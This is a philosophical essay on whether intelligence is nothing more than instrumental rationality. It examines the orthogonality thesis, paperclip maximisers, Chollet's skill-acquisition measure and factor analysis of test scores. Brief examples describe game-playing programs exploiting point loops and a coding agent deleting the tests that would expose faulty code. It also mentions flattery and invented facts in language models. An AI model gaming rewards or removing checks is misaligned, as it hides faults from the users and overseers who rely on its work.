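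Häggström admits that his reply is a little circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. He thinks the assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out. He also considers an intermediate possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, that reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals, but not to just any goal.

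Müller and Cannon considered the opposite assumption, that no goal is better than any other, in which case reflection could not reveal a better one. They thought anyone who relied on this assumption should say so and defend it. They also thought it would leave people unable to discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts that there are objective moral truths and still argues about ethics almost every day.

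### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A person can judge an end without being moved by the judgement. The birdwatcher could write a perceptive essay about how the ranking had spoiled her mornings, then drive to the reservoir to add five more species.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses this distinction to defend the orthogonality thesis. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could answer moral questions better than anyone alive and still want nothing but paperclips. It would know which goal was morally right but would usually have no instrumental reason to adopt that goal. Dung's own summary of the paper gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. Losing that desire would be bad by the standard of his goal, because he might then join the other team.

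Many philosophers think knowledge and motivation are more closely connected than this. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral facts. If both views are true, a superintelligence that knew the moral facts would seem bound to act on them.

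Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist will say that the machine did not really judge killing to be wrong, perhaps because it used the word without fully meaning it. This doesn't rule out such a machine or make it less dangerous. Many internalists also hold weaker views, on which the motivation that comes with a moral judgement can be outweighed, or arises only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

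Müller and Cannon therefore haven't shown that general intelligence would save us from the paperclip maximiser. For that, the machine must be able to judge its goal, the judgement must motivate it to change that goal, and the new goal must be better. They make a good case for the first condition. They also consider moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who appeals to this possibility has to defend it and no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. On Dung's reading, however, the thesis itself allows a machine to have moral insight and bad goals.

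Häggström and Dung's argument requires only that a machine could judge its goal without being moved by that judgement. This possibility does not support the reduction claim, which says that intelligence is nothing more than instrumental rationality. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything they say about the paperclip maximiser. If judging whether an end is worth having is part of intelligence, and is not just a way of choosing means, then the reduction claim is false even if the judgement never changes what the agent does.

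The distinction also affects what a maximiser would lose, because understanding an interest doesn't protect it. A machine might fully understand why people care which twin is which, or why a mathematician wants a more illuminating proof, and still delete the information to make room for its own task.

Such judgements clearly do move people sometimes, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might differ. The first is that our true final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This makes people resemble machines, but it leaves out most of what people want for its own sake. People take up and abandon friendships, causes and subjects of study that are not means to anything else. His second explanation is more convincing. In reinforcement learning, the reward function comes from outside the system, and programmers can train a system to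 be very good at maximising almost any reward. Some programs that play video games, for example, found ways to collect points by going round in circles and became extremely good at it without ever playing the game as intended.

Dung says that defeating the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Peter Railton comes closest to showing this among the philosophers Dung discusses. Drawing partly on studies of psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, a machine that learned to be highly intelligent would probably, though not necessarily, also become moral. Dung leaves open whether training on any arbitrary reward could produce the ability to handle many complex real-world tasks.

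His summary also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish families, and didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with the regime.

Most people seem to expect intelligence and goodness to go together in machines. Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* In two of them, participants rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence, and then rated it as more moral. Across the studies, people inferred that a more intelligent machine would be better at moral judgement and more motivated to act morally. The definition of superintelligence supports the first inference but gives little support to the second.

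### Whether every part of intelligence serves a goal

Häggström says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He thinks it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

Häggström can account for curiosity without much difficulty. A birdwatcher's wish to know which warbler she is looking at is an end, and her skill at finding out serves that end. He has more difficulty with how she came to have the wish. When a friend pointed out the difference between two songs, hearing it served none of her existing goals but gave her a new one. Häggström could reply that good hearing is useful in general, and that an ability doesn't have to serve a goal every time someone uses it.

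He could say much the same about perceiving objects. The infants who looked longer when a toy was missing had no use for the toy, but keeping track of objects would help them get almost everything they later wanted. The man who had to pick out the blue cup before he could want it is a better counterexample, but his ability to pick things out still serves his goals every day. If a counterexample must be an ability that serves no goal, neither curiosity nor object perception qualifies, and perhaps nothing could.

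It is easy for something to be useful to someone who has ends. Strong legs and good teeth serve many goals, but having them does not consist in choosing means to ends. To support the reduction claim, Häggström would have to show that every aspect of intelligence is a matter of choosing means, not just that every aspect is useful to someone who has ends. Picking out the cup is a counterexample to the reduction claim if we count it as part of intelligence.

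Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon still holds, because his argument requires a machine with every human cognitive ability and a fixed final goal, whether or not some of those abilities are more than instrumental.

### Finding out what one's goal is

When the birdwatcher asks whether the ranking is worth climbing, Häggström can say she is testing it against a deeper goal, such as having a good life. That goal is too vague to test anything against until she has some idea of what a good life would be for her. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks machines would have the same difficulty, even with a goal as dull as making paperclips.

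A machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at a touch, and clips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Its programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so it would have to learn the rest of its goal for itself.

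Petersen recognises that learning a final goal looks impossible. If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and isn't learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

His solution is specificationism, an older view in ethics that part of practical reasoning consists in filling in ends too vague to act on. The standard for filling them in is coherence, meaning how well an agent's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but it can still rule goals out. A goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to change, and so does a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist. Scrooge, in Dickens's story, may always have wanted happiness, but that goal told him very little about what to do. Most of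 his reasoning went into working out what happiness consisted of, rather than finding a better means to it than money.

This is a serious problem for the reduction claim. Deciding what counts as a paperclip is not a means to making paperclips, and even an agent perfectly skilled at choosing means can't use that skill until this is decided. A defender could design a machine whose final goal is to satisfy a fixed criterion, so that learning the details becomes a means to satisfying it. Bostrom favours roughly this design, but as Petersen points out, nobody knows how to specify the criterion either.

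Petersen's example doesn't yet threaten the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that has decided not to count staples still wants paperclips. His argument from coherence to ethics begins with Sharon Street's version of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom had allowed that such a person could be excellent at getting what she wants. Petersen replies that she works against herself and violates Bostrom's own principle that agents have reason to preserve their goals.

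A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Software can copy itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen thinks it would also see itself as a successor of the people who designed it, and would use their goals to work out the details of its own. Their goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. He thinks that doing this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

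The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what one's makers were aiming at to sharing that aim. Natural selection shaped human desires in ways that led to children, yet many people who understand this decide not to have any. Coherence doesn't seem to require kindness either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

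### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Petersen's machine has a goal before it starts working out the details. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values start guiding living things much earlier. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, without the animal having to work out that poison would interfere with its plans. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. Heylighen includes pain, fear and curiosity among them, and says that no single utility function adds them all up.

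Heylighen thinks perception works similarly. Vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background, so what an animal sees reflects what matters to it. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that Bostrom was wrong to treat intelligence and values as independent.

Heylighen's main reason applies to machines too. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. That is more than there are particles in the universe, and chess is far simpler than ordinary life. An agent that tried to work out how every possible course of events would affect its goal would never act. An agent needs some prior sense of what is relevant, and he thinks values provide it.

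He is probably right that an intelligent agent can't deduce everything it should attend to from one final goal. But that doesn't establish which values it needs. AlphaZero also ignores nearly all of those sequences, because it has learned in training which positions tend to lead to a win. Its excellent sense of relevance has nothing to do with pain, fear or kindness. If an agent can learn what is relevant to winning at chess, it might also learn what is relevant to making paperclips. An intelligent agent could then need values of some kind, but they wouldn't have to be good.

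Heylighen thinks large language models avoid this danger because they learn human values as well as knowledge from human writing. A model will almost certainly complete a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong" rather than "a sport". For the same reason, he says, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose people as raw material.

Myers and Everett give reasons to doubt that training on human writing is enough to give a model good values. They accept that more capable models today tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Capable models that haven't had this training, or that have been retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same agreement. Myers and Everett also point out that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and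 good values, because it concerns only what is possible. And a model that can predict what decent people write can usually also predict what villains say in novels, so its knowledge of human values doesn't determine which ones it will act on.

Heylighen's inclusion of curiosity suggests a better argument than the one about language models. Perhaps no agent could learn its way around a large, unfamiliar world unless it wanted to know things it had no use for yet. Intelligence would then require at least one particular final end, the kind of connection Dung says a critic of the orthogonality thesis must show. But Heylighen doesn't show this, and a paperclip maximiser could explore simply because it expected some of what it found to be useful later.

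## Whether intelligence can be one thing without being means-ends reasoning

If intelligence includes picking out a cup, understanding a proof and judging whether a ranking is worth climbing, it may be only a loose collection of abilities. The reduction claim avoids this problem. If intelligence is nothing more than instrumental rationality, then memory, eyesight and logic all belong to it because they help an agent reach its goals. Anyone who rejects the claim has to find something else that unites these abilities, or accept that nothing does.

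A good replacement would have to do four things:

- apply to animals and machines as well as people
- cover perception and understanding as well as planning
- allow degrees, so that one agent can have more of it than another
- explain why the abilities it includes belong together

A definition can easily meet some of these requirements by failing others. A list of every clever thing people do would cover perception and understanding, but wouldn't explain why the items belong together. "Whatever IQ tests measure" allows degrees but doesn't apply to an octopus. Legg and Hutter's measure does well except on perception and understanding, which count only if they increase an agent's reward. A replacement also shouldn't rely on goals implicitly, since it might then just restate the reduction claim.

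### Behaviour that suits the circumstances

Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, looks for a notion of intelligence that psychologists, AI researchers and students of animal behaviour could share. Published definitions disagree, but he notices the same four features recurring in them. He proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. A jackdaw that steals food from bins would qualify if it could do so in both parks and railway stations, coped with a new kind of lid, acted in order to get the food, and gave up methods that had failed.

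This account applies easily to animals and machines, because it doesn't matter what a system is made of or how it works inside. It also allows degrees of intelligence, since behaviour can be more or less general and flexible. Some researchers find a little intelligence even in bacteria and plants. Coelho Mollo would rather set a rough threshold. He says systems below it may still have cognition, meaning internal processes that help guide behaviour, but he thinks calling them slightly intelligent as well would add nothing.

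On Coelho Mollo's account, perception counts towards intelligence only if it makes a difference to behaviour. Suppose two people are standing still by a willow. One has worked out that the bird in it is a chiffchaff, and the other is just enjoying the view. They would behave differently if asked what the bird was. Coelho Mollo allows a version of his account based on how a system is disposed to behave, and that version could count this difference.

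Understanding is harder to fit into this account. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves just like a person but only looks up sensible responses in a gigantic table covering every possible input. Coelho Mollo replies that nobody could build such a machine, and that he is offering a practical way to recognise intelligence, which can fail in contrived cases. A practical test is enough for a biologist watching jackdaws. But this approach makes the four features symptoms of intelligence, as he himself calls them, and leaves open what intelligence is.

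He believes that the four features belong together because we can't fully define one without the others, and he takes goal-directedness to be the most basic. He thinks we can't even tell whether behaviour is flexible without knowing the system's needs and goals, because flexible behaviour has to change in a way that suits them.

He still distinguishes intelligence from rationality. Deep Blue chose its chess moves rationally, but he doesn't count it as intelligent, because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a low score for the same reason. He therefore distinguishes intelligence from skill at choosing means in one area, but not from that skill across many areas.

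### Learning new skills efficiently

A chess program can play brilliantly because its programmers gave it a great deal of knowledge or practice. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill gained this way is no evidence of intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this standard, someone who learns to tell two warblers' songs apart in two mornings has shown more intelligence than someone who needs ten, even if they are equally good at it by the end of the summer.

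It also matters how far the new situations differ from the ones in training. Chollet measures this with the notion of complexity that Legg and Hutter used, the length of the shortest program:

Generalisation difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

- *H(solution)* is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough in new situations.
- *H(solution | training solution)* is the length of the shortest program that could produce that solution if it started from the training solution, which is the shortest program that did the task perfectly in training.

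If the solution is 1,000 bits long and a further program of 200 bits could produce it from the training solution, the difficulty is 0.2. It is 0 if the training solution already works in the new situations.

Chollet also warns that the training solution, because it is as short as possible, leaves out everything that training didn't require, and some of that may be useful later. The argument about object perception has a very similar premise, that a maximiser keeps a distinction only as far as the distinction serves its goal.

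This account still involves goals in several places. Every task has a scoring function that rates each response. Someone also has to decide how much skill at each task is worth, which Chollet calls a subjective choice. And he assumes that the system aims to become highly skilled, without trying to explain why it should.

However, these are standards of success that the learner need not have adopted as its own ends. A retired grandmaster might still beat almost anyone but be unable to learn a new opening. He would be very good at choosing means to win, yet have little of what Chollet calls intelligence. Chollet's definition therefore differs from the reduction claim, although applying the definition requires first deciding what counts as doing well.

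This definition also explains why memory, attention and reasoning are all parts of intelligence, since they turn experience into skill. It covers understanding to the extent that someone who understands a proof can adapt it to a new problem faster than someone who has memorised it. But if understanding made no difference to what a person could learn to do, it wouldn't count as intelligence, and here the definition is no better than Legg and Hutter's.

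Chollet deliberately leaves part of perception out of what he wants a test to measure. He follows a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. For example, they expect an object to hold together as it moves and not to vanish. He thinks a fair test should take these assumptions for granted, so that differences in scores reflect something else. He therefore assumes that test-takers can already see a scene as made up of objects.

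Inborn ways of learning, by contrast, he says are intelligence. But he admits that the line between the two is a matter of degree, and that the brain's mechanism for navigation could fall on either side. So it is hard to see why the ability to learn about objects should be part of intelligence when the ability to see them isn't, except that this makes for a fairer test.

The definition is weakest when used to compare species. In Chollet's view, any measure of intelligence has to be tied to a range of tasks, and for now human tasks are the only range we can assess. People's abilities are more specialised than they seem. People shown a few points on a map find something close to the shortest route through all of them, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule. A researcher could choose tasks that suit an octopus, but would have no obvious way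 to compare its score with a person's.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* doesn't claim to give the "one true" definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about that paper, one speaker replies that efficient learning is certainly a sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word. A woman who realises that a ranking isn't worth climbing seems to have used her intelligence, although she may not have acquired any skill.

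### Where problems come from

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, ask where agents and their problems come from. Legg and Hutter started with an agent, an environment and a goal that were already distinct. The goal had to be a particular one, because whatever an agent did for some goals would hinder others. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that the process by which an agent comes to have a particular goal is itself intelligent, and that general intelligence begins with forming problems, well before solving them.

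They call this process open-ended intelligence, or individuation, a word they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. By individuation they mean the process by which any individual takes shape, which is much broader than picking out an object in perception. One of their examples is an argument between two people. As the two settle some points, their agreement affects what they can argue about next. Nobody could have deduced the outcome from what the two believed at the start. If they have no common language, they must also work out what counts as a signal, such as whether a strong hug is friendly or a veiled threat.

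This account gives perception a central place. Weinbaum and Veitas describe intelligence as "sense-making", in which a world of separate things and relations takes shape for an agent. This is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's view that the world isn't already divided into objects before anyone notices them. Weinbaum and Veitas's account also fits the birdwatcher's history. Before her friend pointed out the difference between the two songs, there was only one kind of song for her, so she didn't have an unsolved problem about which warbler was singing.

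But the account applies to far too much. Weinbaum and Veitas think that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else, and they find limited intelligence in rivers, galaxies and wars. A notion this broad isn't biased towards humans, but it is little help in explaining how a crow differs from a thunderstorm. They also say that open-ended intelligence can never be described clearly, which makes it difficult to judge whether one thing has more of it than another.

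Weinbaum and Veitas's account also reintroduces goals, though only in hindsight. They concede that they still think of intelligence as solving problems. In their view, an animal is a solution to a problem that nobody had stated, and we can identify the problem only by looking at the animal. A heron's long legs, for example, solve the problem of wading. But by the same method, a heap of stones at the bottom of a cliff solves the problem of where the stones should come to rest. Every outcome solves some problem if we can choose the problem afterwards, just as every action maximises utility if we can infer the preferences from the action.

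We can reject the claims about rivers and still accept that an intelligent agent has to work out what its problem is. Petersen's machine must decide whether staples are paperclips before it can make paperclips, and we can accept this example without calling evolution intelligent.

Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, keeps the agent but treats its motives as part of its intelligence. Guan points out that people can succeed without being intelligent, as when a man gets rich because house prices happen to rise in his neighbourhood. This example is not a problem for Legg and Hutter, who could reply that the man would do badly in most other environments. In Guan's alternative, intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. But an agent can change its motives foolishly as well as intelligently. To tell the difference,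 we need a standard other than how well the change serves the old motives, and Petersen's standard of coherence is one possibility.

### Calling the rest wisdom

We could reserve the word "intelligence" for means-ends reasoning, rather than broaden it, and use another word for the rest. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, suggests "wisdom". On his account, an intelligent system accepts a goal and pursues it, whereas a wise one evaluates whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. He has in mind a separate layer that engineers could add to an AI system. Before the system acted, this layer would check how far ahead the system was considering consequences, whose interests it was counting, and whether it might cause irreversible damage. The system wouldn't have to be virtuous or conscious.

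A critic might say that this is just more intelligence, because the distant future, other people and irreversible losses affect an agent's chances of reaching almost any goal. Chang takes this objection seriously, but replies that, by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an extremely intelligent machine could still have a terrible goal. But as Müller and Cannon pointed out, "intelligence" has the narrow sense in that thesis, so we can't use the thesis to decide whether to prefer that sense.

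Chang's main examples may even help the critic. A man with back pain takes painkillers and never finds out about the injury causing it. He presumably wants a healthy back, so he has chosen a bad means. A coding agent, told to clean up a project's files, deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. Its user presumably wanted working code, so an agent better at serving her goals would have kept the tests. A better example of intelligence without wisdom would be Dung's superintelligence, which understands morality but still wants only paperclips.

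Changing the name doesn't show whether a machine that is good at pursuing goals will also be good at judging them, or whether training one ability improves the other. Chang thinks engineers must install wisdom, because it won't appear by itself as systems become more capable. His evidence is that flattery, invented facts and unsafe use of tools have persisted through several generations of language models. Greater capability therefore hasn't eliminated these faults, though it may have made some of them rarer.

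Separate words for intelligence and wisdom could still be useful. If a company reports that its new model is more intelligent, customers who distinguish the two will know to ask whether it is also wiser. At present that second question is harder to answer. Chang admits that there are benchmarks for intelligence but at best a collection of cases for wisdom, and that the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

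The bigger difficulty is that "wisdom" covers only part of what means-ends reasoning leaves out. Picking out a blue cup on a draining board and seeing why a proof works aren't ways of questioning a goal. We would need more words for those abilities, and we would still have to ask whether they have anything in common with planning.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They include motivation because an agent can't work towards a goal unless some situations are better for it than others. But they regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait rather than part of intelligence, so an uncaring algorithm that only followed instructions could be intelligent. They chose the four properties by comparing five established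 definitions, which is a reasonable method but doesn't explain how the properties are related.

Skill with means already has a name, "instrumental rationality", and Armstrong would have been happy to call it "efficiency". We could therefore let "intelligence" keep the broader meaning it often has in ordinary speech. This choice of words would change nothing about people or machines, and engineers would still have to find out which abilities occur together.

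### Denying that intelligence is one thing

People who say that intelligence is one thing may mean that it has a single definition, a single scale, or a single underlying cause. Someone can accept one of these and deny another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give intelligence a single definition, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but deny that it has a single scale. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighing them against each other would be arbitrary. Two equally plausible models might therefore give the same system very different scores.

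Our intelligence looks general to us because we spend our time where it works. Almost all of our plans would fail in the deep sea, but that wouldn't make us stupid. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, in unfamiliar combinations. They conclude that we shouldn't dismiss an AI system for a single bizarre mistake, any more than we dismiss people for being fooled by optical illusions. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't establish that a machine has general ability.

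They also see no clear reason to put visual perception in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room is very complex, and they think it takes intelligence. If we leave vision out of intelligence, we exclude a large part of most people's mental lives, but if we include it, they think we have invented a category that we could just as well have drawn differently.

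This is a serious challenge to anyone looking for a broad, unified notion of intelligence. But it doesn't support opponents of the reduction claim, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel still define intelligence by the achievement of goals. Even if intelligence has thousands of dimensions, they could all be kinds of skill with means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably count seeing a chiffchaff in a willow as intelligent because it achieves something the birdwatcher wants.

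Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single kind of ability that could be defined. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes them as pluralists and contrasts them with realists, who believe in a single, universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. For example, desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have gone and in which direction. This works very well in an empty desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people are solving the same problem, planning a route when you aren't sure where everything is. A pluralist replies that it is a single problem only to an outside observer.

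If pluralists judge each system only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, they have to count every species that has survived as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a word is no use for explaining anything if it applies to everything. Pluralists could stop using the word and ask how dangerous, efficient or inventive a system is.

Oldenburg and colleagues allow for positions in between. A researcher might believe in one underlying process but test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure that process. They use Chollet's test as an example of realist methods because it produces a single measure of general ability. But Chollet thinks it is a mistake to aim for universal intelligence and calls human intelligence highly specialised, so he seems to hold one of these intermediate positions.

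Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that part of the disagreement about intelligence is about values. "Intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and evaluates, so people who value different things will define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which seems to treat other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which requires a body.

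They think the reduction claim, which they call the instrumentality thesis, is another such choice. Engineers who accept it will tend to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and can't question those goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to consider a different future, in which intelligent machines could disagree with us about which goals are worth pursuing.

This is a good reason to take the choice of words seriously. But an engineer who accepts the narrow definition could still build a machine that questions its goals, as Chang proposes to do, calling it wisdom. And a concept can involve values without being a mix of unrelated things. Calling someone unhealthy is partly a value judgement, but doctors can still discover that a patient's fever and rash have the same cause.

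### Whether test scores share a common cause

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which nobody can observe directly. If *g* were a real cause, it could explain why very different abilities belong together, regardless of how philosophers define intelligence.

Psychologists look for such factors with factor analysis, a method for calculating whether one or a few unobserved variables could account for the correlations among many scores. If every pair of tests in a set has a correlation of 0.5, a single ability could produce this if its correlation with each test was about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

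But the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 25 abilities, so their correlation will be about 25 / 50 = 0.5. A factor analysis would find a general factor here too.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report this kind of criticism. Factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the scores, but it can't rule out other explanations. One response is to treat *g* as a convenient summary of the correlations rather than a cause of anything, but then *g* no longer explains why the abilities belong together. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what the tests test.

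Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could extract a general factor from them. It wouldn't follow that a fit person could manage any physical task, since even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus.

A general factor also describes only how the members of a group differ. If everyone who took a visual puzzle test could separate the shapes from the background equally well, this ability would contribute nothing to the correlations, even though nobody could solve the puzzles without it. Individuation could therefore be essential to human intelligence without being reflected in *g*.

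Researchers have looked for a similar factor in machines. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, José Hernández-Orallo and others ran a factor analysis on the results of machine experiments in 2021, and assumed that *g* is a real cause in people. The objection about other explanations applies here too. For example, a company with more computers and data can train a model that is better at translation, mathematics and programming. The scores would rise together even if the model used separate skills for each, much as children at a well-funded school may do better in both French and chemistry.

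The result would also depend on which machines the researchers included. Suppose they tested a chess program, a translation program and a face-recognition program on all three tasks, and each scored 1 on its own task and 0 on the others. The correlation between any two tasks would be −0.5, which would not suggest a common ability. A group of language models trained on much the same text could easily produce positive correlations, which would suggest one.

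Even if researchers found a single cause of good scores in both people and machines, it might not be instrumental rationality. Fast mental processing or a good memory could raise every score, and both are as useful for understanding a proof as for planning a robbery. Mental tests can't easily separate skill at choosing means from understanding, because both help candidates get the answers right, which is the goal the examiner gives everyone. The tests also don't measure how well people judge their goals, so a candidate who leaves because she has good reasons to think the test isn't worth her time will score nothing.

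To find out whether the factor is instrumental rationality, researchers would have to study how well people pursue their own ends. They could ask people what they intend to do in the coming year, such as save a certain amount or learn to identify warblers, and then record whether they choose sensible means and use them. If choosing and using sensible means were much more closely related to *g* than perception and understanding are, the reduction claim would gain some support as an account of what the tests measure. It could still be false of intelligence, because if the tests left out perception and the judging of ends, those abilities could not have affected the scores.
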